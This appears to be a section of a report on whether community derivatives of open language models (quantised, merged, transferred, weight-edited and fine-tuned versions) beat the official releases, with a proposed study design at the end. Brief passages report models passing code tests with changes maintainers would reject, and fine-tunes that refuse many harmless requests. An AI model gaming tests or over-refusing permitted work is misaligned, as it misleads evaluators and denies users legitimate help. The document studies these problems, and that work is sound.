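Quantisation can still give a user a better model by letting them run a larger one. At four bits per weight instead of 16, a computer can hold a model with nearly four times as many weights. The larger model is still better after quantisation whenever its lead over the smaller one at full precision exceeds what it loses to rounding.

In the table above, the four-bit 14B model scores 70.3%, compared with 63.3% for the 16-bit 7B model, and needs less memory, roughly 10 gigabytes rather than 15. Liu and colleagues found that even at three bits, two 32B models beat the 16-bit 7B model by about 17 points on programming while taking up about as much memory, around 14.5 gigabytes. The larger models take longer to answer, however.

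The advantage shrinks when the two models score similarly at full precision. The 32B model leads the 14B model by only 2.6 points there, and at three bits it scores slightly below the 14B model at 16 bits, although it still needs only about half as much memory. The rule also assumes that both models come from the same family and period.

### Long inputs and home-made files

Four-bit quantisation lowered the long-input RULER scores above by 1.7 points at 8B and 1.1 at 70B. RULER tests whether a model can find, trace and combine pieces of information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) used other tests and methods in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* Their eight-bit copies lost less than 1% on average, but four-bit copies lost up to 59% on some long-input tasks. The losses varied greatly between models and quantisation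 methods, so an average from one study is a poor guide to a particular file.

That caution applies especially to GGUF files, the format most people use at home. Their makers often mix precisions, for example keeping sensitive parts of the model at six bits and the rest at four, so two files labelled as four-bit can differ in size and quality. The studies above used formats designed mainly for servers, so their figures are only a rough guide to what a GGUF conversion loses. The most direct check is to run the file and the 16-bit original on the same questions, including some as long and difficult as those the user cares about.

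### Changed answers behind equal scores

A modified model can score almost the same as the original while answering many questions differently. Suppose the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Its quantised copy gets 40 of those wrong but answers 35 of the other 300 correctly, so it gets 695. The score has dropped by half a percentage point, but 75 answers have changed between right and wrong.

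*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports many "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in compressed models whose accuracy had barely moved. Rounding would be expected to cause flips in both directions. When a model scores two options almost equally, a small disturbance can reverse their order, and the new top option is sometimes the right answer. The gains and losses then largely cancel in the total. The compressed models also did noticeably worse in open-ended conversation, although their multiple-choice scores showed little sign of this.

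The paired formula from the section on fair scoring shows why this may not be visible in a benchmark score. With 75 disagreements in 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.075/1,000), or 0.9 points, which is too large to distinguish a half-point loss from chance. Once both models have answered the questions, counting the flips requires no extra runs. If the models sample their answers at random, however, the evaluator also needs a second run of the original, because some answers would change even without quantisation.

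Kurtić and colleagues compared full responses instead. They gave the original and quantised Llama models the same prompts and always took the most probable token. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, the quantised versions of the large models averaged 0.70 and those of the 8B model 0.62. On a measure of similarity in meaning, they scored 0.96 and 0.95. The quantised versions mostly expressed the same content in different words. But two answers can score as nearly identical in meaning even if they differ in one important number, so this measure doesn't replace marking the answers.

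Someone who only wants a generally capable assistant can probably ignore this, but anyone who has tested the original on a fixed task, such as sorting insurance claims, should repeat the test on the quantised copy even if its benchmark scores match the original's.

### Averaging weights and adding differences

Merging, unlike rounding, is an attempt to make a better model. For two models with weights W₁ and W₂, the weighted average is

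W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 1

Another method starts from the ancestor's weights W₀ and adds what each fine-tune changed:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

Researchers call this task arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained version, 0.56 in a mathematics fine-tune and 0.48 in a coding fine-tune. Averaging the two fine-tunes equally gives 0.52. Adding both differences in full to the pretrained weight gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.54. Setting both λs to one half gives 0.52 again, because the equal average is a special case of task arithmetic.

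In this example the two fine-tunes change the weight in opposite directions, and either merge weakens at least one of the changes. More elaborate methods are designed to reduce such conflicts. TIES, for instance, discards the smallest changes and then keeps only those that agree with the dominant direction for each weight.

The best-known successful merge comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. They took three fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English, and used a search program to try different mixing proportions for different layers. The program scored each merge on practice problems, kept the best mixes and varied them. On 250 separate Japanese word problems, the three source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and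 30.0%, and the merge scored 52.0%.

A lead of 22 points over the best source model is far too large to be luck on 250 questions. The scoring slightly favoured the merge, though, because a solution counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so the English mathematics models could lose marks on problems they had solved. The merge combined two skills that separate source models already had. The comparison also includes no strong official release, since the official Mistral models were weak at mathematics.

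Merges of less carefully chosen models do worse. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on twelve fine-tunes of each of four models, using sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six, reliably improved performance. The more elaborate methods usually made the merged model clearly worse.

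These results are consistent with each other if merging works mainly when the parent models have complementary skills and someone searches for good proportions. Such a search can also favour a merge that scores well by chance, but Akiba's team tested the selected model on questions not used in the search.

### Running some layers twice

A language model passes its calculations through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The developer David Noel Ng took a fine-tune of that model and, without changing any weights, duplicated a block of seven layers near the middle so that the calculation goes through them twice. The result, RYS-XLarge, had 87 layers and about 78 billion weights, and it reached the top of the leaderboard in 2024.

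Ng tried thousands of possible blocks and chose among them using two small tests of his own, one of difficult mental arithmetic and one of judging people's emotions. Neither test was part of the leaderboard, so he did not directly fit the choice to the leaderboard's questions. RYS-XLarge's average was about one point higher than its parent's. It improved most in multi-step reasoning and competition mathematics, and did slightly worse at following exact instructions.

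This one-point gain is over the parent model, which was itself a community fine-tune, rather than over Alibaba's official version. The longer model also needs nearly a tenth more memory and computation. Still, it is surprising that a model can run some of its layers twice without breaking down, and the result suggests that some middle layers perform computations that benefit from repetition. One leaderboard entry is not enough to tell how widely this holds.

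### Moving a fine-tune to a newer model

A developer who has fine-tuned one version of a model may want to keep the benefit when the next version appears. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried copying the change across instead of repeating the training:

new model = newer pretrained version + (older fine-tune − older pretrained version)

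They took the difference between Meta's instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 pretrained | With the Llama 3.0 difference | Official Llama 3.1 instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
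| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Average | 46.7 | 62.3 | 67.6 |

The transferred version scores 15.6 points above the pretrained one and 5.3 below the official instruction-tuned one. It beats the official version on two of the six tests, but its 1.3-point lead on GPQA is well within the noise for a test with a few hundred questions. Llama 3.0's own instruction-tuned version averages 60.9 on these tests, so most of the ability evidently transferred with the difference, and the newer pretraining added only 1.4 points.

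In the other direction, adding Llama 3.1's difference to Llama 3.0 gave an average score of 63.8, about three points above the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.0. A user would still do better to download the official Llama 3.1, unless they need to use the older model.

Transferring weight changes between model versions may be most useful for languages that the official developer neglected. Lin's team fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each set of weight changes to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On a translated general-knowledge test, the score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. The baseline was appropriate because it was the current official instruction-tuned version. But its Turkish score of 27.7% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing,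 and lower than Llama 3.0's 30.8%. It may have lost marks for its answer format, in which case part of the Turkish gain does not reflect better knowledge of Turkish.

The method works only between closely related models. Lin and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting weight differences to other checkpoints. The fourth checkpoint scored 64.5% on GSM8K by itself. With the third checkpoint's difference it scored 68.6%, but with the first's it fell to 27.5%. The final checkpoint scored higher with the fourth's difference (77.1%) than after its own fine-tuning (75.5%).

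### Weakening the official instruction tuning

The same arithmetic can undo part of what the official developer did. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, mixed each model's pretrained weights with its official instruction-tuned weights:

W = (1 − λ) × pretrained + λ × instruction-tuned

The model is the pretrained version at λ = 0 and the official instruction-tuned version at λ = 1. The study tested nine values of λ, in steps of one eighth, on 18 models. Its benchmark was 21 traditional language tasks, such as classifying texts and extracting facts from them, with worked examples in the prompt. It also used AlpacaEval to measure conversational performance.

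| Model | Pretrained | Official instruction-tuned | Best mixture | Its strength λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | – |

Mixing is one of the few modifications tested against both official versions, and a mixture beat both in 17 of the 18 models. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because İrsoy's team chose the best of nine strengths, seven of them mixtures, using the same tests they report. If all nine were equally good, a mixture would still come first in about 14 of the 18 models by chance. The size of the gains is more convincing. The best mixture led the better official version by more than half a point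 in 15 models and by 2.5 points in Llama-3 8B. Since each figure is an average over 21 tasks, noise probably accounts for only part of a gain that large.

But the mixtures are worse at conversation, as the last column shows. Larger models often allow a compromise. With λ = 5/8, Llama-3 70B did 4.9% better in relative terms than the official version on the language tasks, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by at most 1%. İrsoy and colleagues think that instruction tuning makes models wordier and may make them lose some knowledge, which hurts on tasks that call for a short, exact answer. A mixture could benefit a company that extracts names from financial reports, but the official version is the better choice for a chatbot.

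### An edit to 0.016% of the weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported a much larger gain from a much smaller change. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run the model on batches of practice problems a limited number of times.

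In its optional thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra confirmed this from the model's answers, then wrote short texts with and without repetition and compared the model's internal activity on them. The comparison gave a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that is stronger in the model's activity when it is looping. Astra subtracted this pattern from the output weights of two layers, changing 131,072 weights. In *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, Franzen (2026) reports the results from the team's documentation.

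| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking on | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains the other results. The original model often failed to finish its answers, and the edit reduced those failures. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from making a model better at mathematics. When they tried the procedure on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

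The baseline is the main weakness. Alibaba ships Qwen3.5-0.8B with thinking off, and its documentation warns that thinking mode is prone to loops. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent replication by Jonathan Coletti, who ran both versions in both modes on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

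Anyone using the model as shipped would have lost 2.2 points by installing the edit (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). The fairest comparison uses each version's better mode, and the edit then leads by 4.4 points instead of 40. Even that lead is uncertain, because another user's test of the original with thinking off gave between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the program counted answers.

It is also unclear how repeatable the search is. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the team ran Astra once for each number of practice batches, and that more practice did not always help. Instruction following reached 49.0% with 10 batches, 39.9% with 25 and 62.3% with 50. According to ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, the prompt also gave Astra a hint by mentioning looping as a possible problem. ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego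 showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs.

Others soon matched the edit with ordinary methods. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, replaced that search with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes and changed one eighth as many weights. According to Novaknown, Barry's version scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 50.9% in the same test. However, Barry's best result reused the layers and direction Astra had found.

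*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compares Astra's edit with training. Syed fine-tuned between 140 and about 140,000 of the model's weights on the model's own correct solutions, which took two to nine minutes on one GPU. With thinking on and a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit got 52.1% of MATH-500 right and Syed's strongest edits got about 46%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, because Astra's version still needed many tokens to finish.

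The two changes worked best together. Astra's edit combined with Syed's fine-tune at half strength scored 62.2% at the higher limit, ten points more than Astra's edit alone, and used half as many tokens. That is at least ten points above any reported score for the original with thinking off. Different people ran the tests with different settings, so the exact margin is unreliable, but a gap that large suggests the repaired thinking mode is better than thinking off, which Alibaba recommends. At short lengths, Syed's small fine-tune alone may be enough to beat the original with thinking off. The original scored 30.0% in that mode with a limit of 8,000 tokens, less than the fine-tune scored with half that limit.

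## Checking whether a higher score means better work

A derivative can do better in a fair comparison on clean questions without being much more useful to the person who downloads it. Suppose the teacher who wants a mathematics tutor finds a fine-tune that scores 8 points higher than the official release on a benchmark's word problems. The score is good evidence that the fine-tune is better at solving word problems, but weak evidence that it is a better tutor, because the marking program checks only the final number. A tutor has to explain each step, notice where a pupil went wrong and avoid giving the answer away.

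### What a benchmark has to get right

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A valid tutoring benchmark would cover the main parts of the job, including responding to pupils' mistakes as well as solving clearly stated problems. Its marking would reward what teachers and pupils value, so a correct answer with a confusing explanation would not earn full marks. It would also prevent models from scoring well through shortcuts, such as recalling leaked answers or ruling out implausible options.

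Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well published benchmarks meet conditions like these. From 46,114 papers at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts assessed each paper against a common list of questions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. In 53.4% of the papers, there was some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

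Some of these assessments depended on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so we can't tell from its percentages whether a particular popular test is sound.

Two of its points apply directly to derivatives. The first is that about a fifth of the benchmarks require a special output format, which a fine-tune can learn without learning the subject. The second is that a test may cover only the convenient part of a skill. For example, AIME, the mathematics competition behind many advertised gains, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A fine-tune that does well on AIME may still make mistakes with the awkward figures in a company's accounts.

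### Code that passes its tests

Higher scores on programming benchmarks should be a better sign of better work than higher scores on most other benchmarks, because many of the tasks come from real projects. For each of its 500 issues, SWE-bench Verified runs some tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, and others that should pass both before and after. The model is not shown any of these tests. But in a real project, a maintainer also reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code.

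The evaluation organisation METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' decisions about what to merge. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some rejections reflect differences in taste, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

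Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Most of these defects are probably fixable. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects better prompting would help. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

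The most useful comparison for someone judging a derivative is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. On 95 tasks, Sonnet wrote 51 changes that passed the tests and Opus wrote 60, a gain of about nine points. Yet METR found minimal improvement in the share that also satisfied the maintainers, because Opus had mainly replaced failing changes with ones that passed but were badly written.

The same could happen with a fine-tune. The software-repair version of Qwen3.5-4B solved 275 of the 500 tasks and its parent solved 224. If maintainers would accept 55% of the parent's successful repairs but only 45% of the fine-tune's, each model would have about 124 acceptable repairs, and the gain of 51 would disappear. Nobody has measured these acceptance rates for the two models. But developers often train coding models on attempts that passed a set of tests, or reward them for passing, and neither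 method discourages clumsy code.

### Flawed tests and what they do to a gain

The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an older benchmark, and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

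The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one task could be solved in several ways, but its tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Counting only the flawed tasks found in the audit, at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

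OpenAI's other reason was that solutions had leaked. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tasks had tests so limited that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

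These flaws can bias a comparison in either direction. A test that rejects correct repairs usually lowers the scores of both the parent and the derivative, which hides part of any real gain. But if the derivative was trained on the original repair, it may reproduce the function name the test requires and pass where its parent fails. Tests that check too little can also inflate a gain, because a model trained to pass tests may learn to do only enough to pass them.

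How much flawed tasks distort scores also depends on how good the models are. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and its concern was models scoring near 80%, for which flawed tasks may be a large part of those still unsolved. The Qwen3.5-4B fine-tune rose from 45% to 55%, with many sound tasks still unsolved, so its gain is better evidence of improvement than a ten-point gain near the top would be. The harness adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, however, gained 25 points on 51 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and hard tasks are more likely to be broken.

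### Abilities lost outside the target

A benchmark in the target skill cannot reveal what a fine-tune has lost elsewhere. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for such losses in nearly 30 pairs of models, using twelve public benchmarks. Since an unchanged score can hide changed answers, as in quantised copies, they counted the questions that went from right to wrong after training. They then subtracted the changes that guessing would produce:

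expected by chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy after it, and k is the number of options per question. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training. Chance accounts for 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, of the questions going from right to wrong. If 12% went from right to wrong in total, the model forgot the other 9%.

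| Derivative | Forgotten | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, 8B (mathematics) | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| s1.1, 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| s1.1, 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker2, 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |

OpenThinker improved greatly on AIME'24, but on these broader benchmarks it lost more correct answers than it gained. The larger models in the table showed less forgetting, and so did models such as s1.1 that were trained on small datasets.

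The top row is Nvidia's mathematics fine-tune, the probable winner in the Kahana study's Llama tree. Much of its large loss is probably a failure to follow the answer format. Its mathematics score fell from 30.5% to 15.0% after correction for guessing, although Nvidia's tests show that the model had become better at mathematics. Harmon and colleagues saw the code-reasoning models give a number where the question called for a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. The comparison was also uneven because the parent was a pretrained version, and Harmon's team showed pretrained versions a few examples to teach them the format but gave the fine-tunes none. Failing to answer in the requested format is still a drawback for users, though a better prompt may fix it.

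The training method also seems to affect how much a model forgets. In controlled experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks and models, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned scientific questions faster with supervised fine-tuning but lost more of its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models and could predict forgetting from how far a model's outputs had moved from its parent's. Harmon and colleagues saw no such difference in released models, perhaps because those models also differ in data and size. The training method named on a model's page is therefore not enough to predict what the model has forgotten.

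Losses also appear in ordinary uploads. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eleven public fine-tunes with their parents, the official instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. All eleven scored lower on a mix of general knowledge and reasoning questions, by an average of about 9 points, though one lost only 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The average is not an estimate for all uploads, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe. Both parents are also very small, and small models tend to forget more.

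### Toxicity and safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the official developer's safety work, even when the training data are harmless. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave 2,400 prompts to 28 models and used a classifier to flag hateful or abusive output. They fine-tuned six official versions on Dolly, a harmless set of 15,000 instructions and answers, and also tested two popular community fine-tunes of each. The table gives the share of outputs that the classifier flagged.

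| Official version | As released | After Dolly | Two community fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.0%, 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 4.0%, 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | 8.8% | 2.4%, 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.4%, 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 3.9%, 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 3.6%, 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly made five of the six models more toxic. Eight of the twelve community fine-tunes had higher toxicity rates than their parent models, though several of the differences are too small to mean much. A model's purpose was a poor predictor of how its toxicity changed. A Gemma-2-2B fine-tune designed to refuse less was barely more toxic than its parent, while a Gemma-2B model for customer support had more than twice its parent's rate. None of the community models' pages included safety results. Over 40% of the prompts came from a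 set chosen to provoke severe toxicity, so rates in everyday use would be lower.

Studies of harmful requests give less consistent results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 requests that a model ought to refuse. In every set-up that used the original datasets, the fine-tuned models complied more often than the unmodified ones. But in one set-up, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% when only the random seed for training changed. Compliance rose much less when the team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, so the content of the training data seems to matter more than the act of training.

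*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable overall decline in safety across 235 versions of four official models. Each version was made by training a small addition, such as a LoRA adapter, on harmless data. Safety scores fell by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, but results varied widely. Adapters usually kept or improved safety, while methods that train an artificial prefix for the prompt often reduced it. Of the four official models, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

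Reasoning models may be a particular safety concern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for small official Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The official models are not the parents of the reasoning models, so the reasoning training may not account for the whole gap.

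A better safety score is not always an improvement either, because a model can get one by refusing everything. In Han and Takahashi's audit, a function-calling fine-tune of Qwen3-1.7B scored 18 points higher on harmful requests, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 30 points. For the four Qwen fine-tunes together, the acceptance rate for harmless requests was 20 points lower than their parent's, with almost no change in safety. A safety test should therefore include both harmful and harmless requests.

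### Checks closer to the intended work

The most direct check is to give both models tasks from the work they will do. The teacher could collect fifty real exchanges with pupils, keep them off the web and have a colleague grade each model's replies. OpenAI's GDPval takes a similar approach on a larger scale, with private tasks written by professionals and results graded by trained reviewers. Private tasks reduce the risk of leaks, and a human grader can recognise a good solution that a program would reject. But such tests are expensive, and fifty tasks can reveal only a large difference between the models.

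A blind preference test takes less work when quality is a matter of judgement. The evaluator shows people both models' replies to the same request, in random order and without the models' names, and asks which is better. A split of 60 to 40 in 100 comparisons is only borderline evidence, as with the two software-repair fine-tunes. People can also prefer style over substance, as with the imitations of ChatGPT, so someone who knows the subject should check the facts separately.

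For agent work, the evaluator should run both models in the harness people will use and in at least one other, and record time and tokens as well as successes. The main benefit of the Qwen3.8-27B adapter was that it used fewer tokens, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

Failures also differ in how long they take to find and fix, so a model with a higher score can leave its user with more work. Suppose a derivative completes 60 of 100 tasks and its parent completes 55. Of the derivative's 40 failures, 25 look finished and take an hour each to find and fix, while the other 15 are obvious and take twenty minutes each. Of the parent's 45 failures, 10 look finished and 35 are obvious. The user would spend 30 hours fixing the derivative's failures and about 22 fixing the parent's.

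### Whether benchmark correlations extend to derivatives

The main argument for ordinary benchmarks is that few people can afford checks like these for every model. Kahana and colleagues could score 2,026 models because a program did the marking, while METR needed paid experts to review 296 changes. Anyone can also repeat an automatic test and look for mistakes. METR itself says its results are no reason to stop comparing models by benchmark.

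Defenders add that scores on different benchmarks often rise together, so a few cheap tests can replace many expensive ones. Researchers call agreement between tests of similar abilities convergent validity. They also want discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities agree less. A mathematics test that correlates equally well with tests of every ability probably measures general ability more than mathematics. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

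A correlation across official releases may not hold for derivatives, however. Official releases differ in size and in the amount of pretraining, which affect nearly every ability at once. Derivatives of one parent share all of that. Suppose a benchmark score and a measure of real work each consist of a general part, which they share, and a part of their own. If G is the variance of the general part and S the variance of each separate part, then

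correlation = G/(G + S)

Among official releases, G might be 100 and S 25, which gives a correlation of 0.80. Among derivatives of one parent, G might be only 4, which gives a correlation of 0.14 if S stays the same. Training aimed at the benchmark would lower the correlation further by adding differences in scores that don't correspond to differences in real work.

The results from Harmon and colleagues allow a rough check. The table gives guessing-corrected accuracy on three groups of questions for the official instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and several reasoning fine-tunes of them.

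| Model | Mathematics | Liberal arts | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 3B | 51.0% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Official, 7B | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Official, 14B | 73.8% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| Official, 32B | 80.0% | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| s1.1, from the 7B | 74.2% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| OpenThinker, from the 7B | 71.3% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenThinker3, from the 7B | 81.2% | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| s1.1, from the 32B | 87.8% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
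| OpenThinker2, from the 32B | 91.7% | 85.4% | 85.0% |

Across the official versions, all three scores rise together. If OpenThinker3 followed this pattern, its mathematics score would put it level with the official 32B model in the liberal arts, at about 81%. It scores 67.5%, lower than its parent. The other two 7B fine-tunes also improved in mathematics and got worse in the other subjects, though problems with the answer format may account for part of the decline. The pattern holds up better at 32B, where OpenThinker2 improved in all three.

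Gains from some fine-tuning carry over to other tasks, as OpenThinkerAgent's did to unseen benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks also reward skilful tool use. To judge a derivative by the cheap test, we therefore need to know whether the fine-tunes that gain most over their parents on that test also gain most on the intended work. A correlation between the raw scores of official releases doesn't show this.

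## Designing a study that would answer the question

None of the studies described so far combines a random sample of derivatives, a strong baseline, fresh questions and a retest of the top scorers. One study could do all four with about five million answers, roughly as many as Kahana and colleagues collected. The plan below covers five official releases. Its sample sizes depend on assumptions about how much derivatives differ, and the researchers should first check those assumptions in a pilot with about 30 models.

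### Fixing the claims and listing the derivatives

Before scoring any model, the researchers publish the three claims they will test: that the typical derivative beats the official release, that the best derivative beats it, and that derivatives built for a particular skill beat it at that skill. They also publish their analysis code and the smallest gain they would consider worthwhile, say 2 percentage points. Publishing all this first stops them from switching to whichever claim turns out to be true.

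The five releases should come from different developers and be at least three months old, since the best derivatives on the Open LLM Leaderboard mostly stopped improving after about a month. At least one release should have had light official tuning, and at least one should have had extensive tuning. If Mistral's derivatives gained so much because the official version was weak, derivatives of the lightly tuned release should again gain the most.

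Next, the researchers should list every public derivative. On Hugging Face, uploaders can tag a model with its parent and the kind of modification. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a search of these tags for fine-tunes and adapters of four small models. The search included near-duplicate parent names, because people who start from the instruction-tuned version may tag that instead of the pretrained one. It found 2,688 distinct derivatives. Some kinds of modification were rare. In January 2026, the site listed 234 fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only two merges. Uploaders sometimes leave tags out, so the researchers should also look for untagged derivatives by comparing models' weights or the probabilities they assign to text.

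### Drawing the sample

The researchers group the derivatives on each release's list by kind of modification and number of downloads, for example under 200, 200 to 10,000 and over 10,000. They draw 200 derivatives at random from each list, in proportion to the size of each group. They also test the 30 most downloaded derivatives, whether or not the random draw included them.

The study needs both groups because a "typical" modification could mean one typical of what people upload or one typical of what people use. Suppose the three download bands contain 85%, 14% and 1% of uploads but 1%, 9% and 90% of downloads, and their average gains are −15, −6 and +1 points. The average upload is then 13.6 points worse than the official release, while the average download is 0.2 points better. The study should report both figures.

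Download counts need cleaning before anyone uses them as weights. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. They counted at most one download per user per day and, for many analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Public data are less precise, so outsiders should check whether the result changes when they leave out the most suspicious counts.

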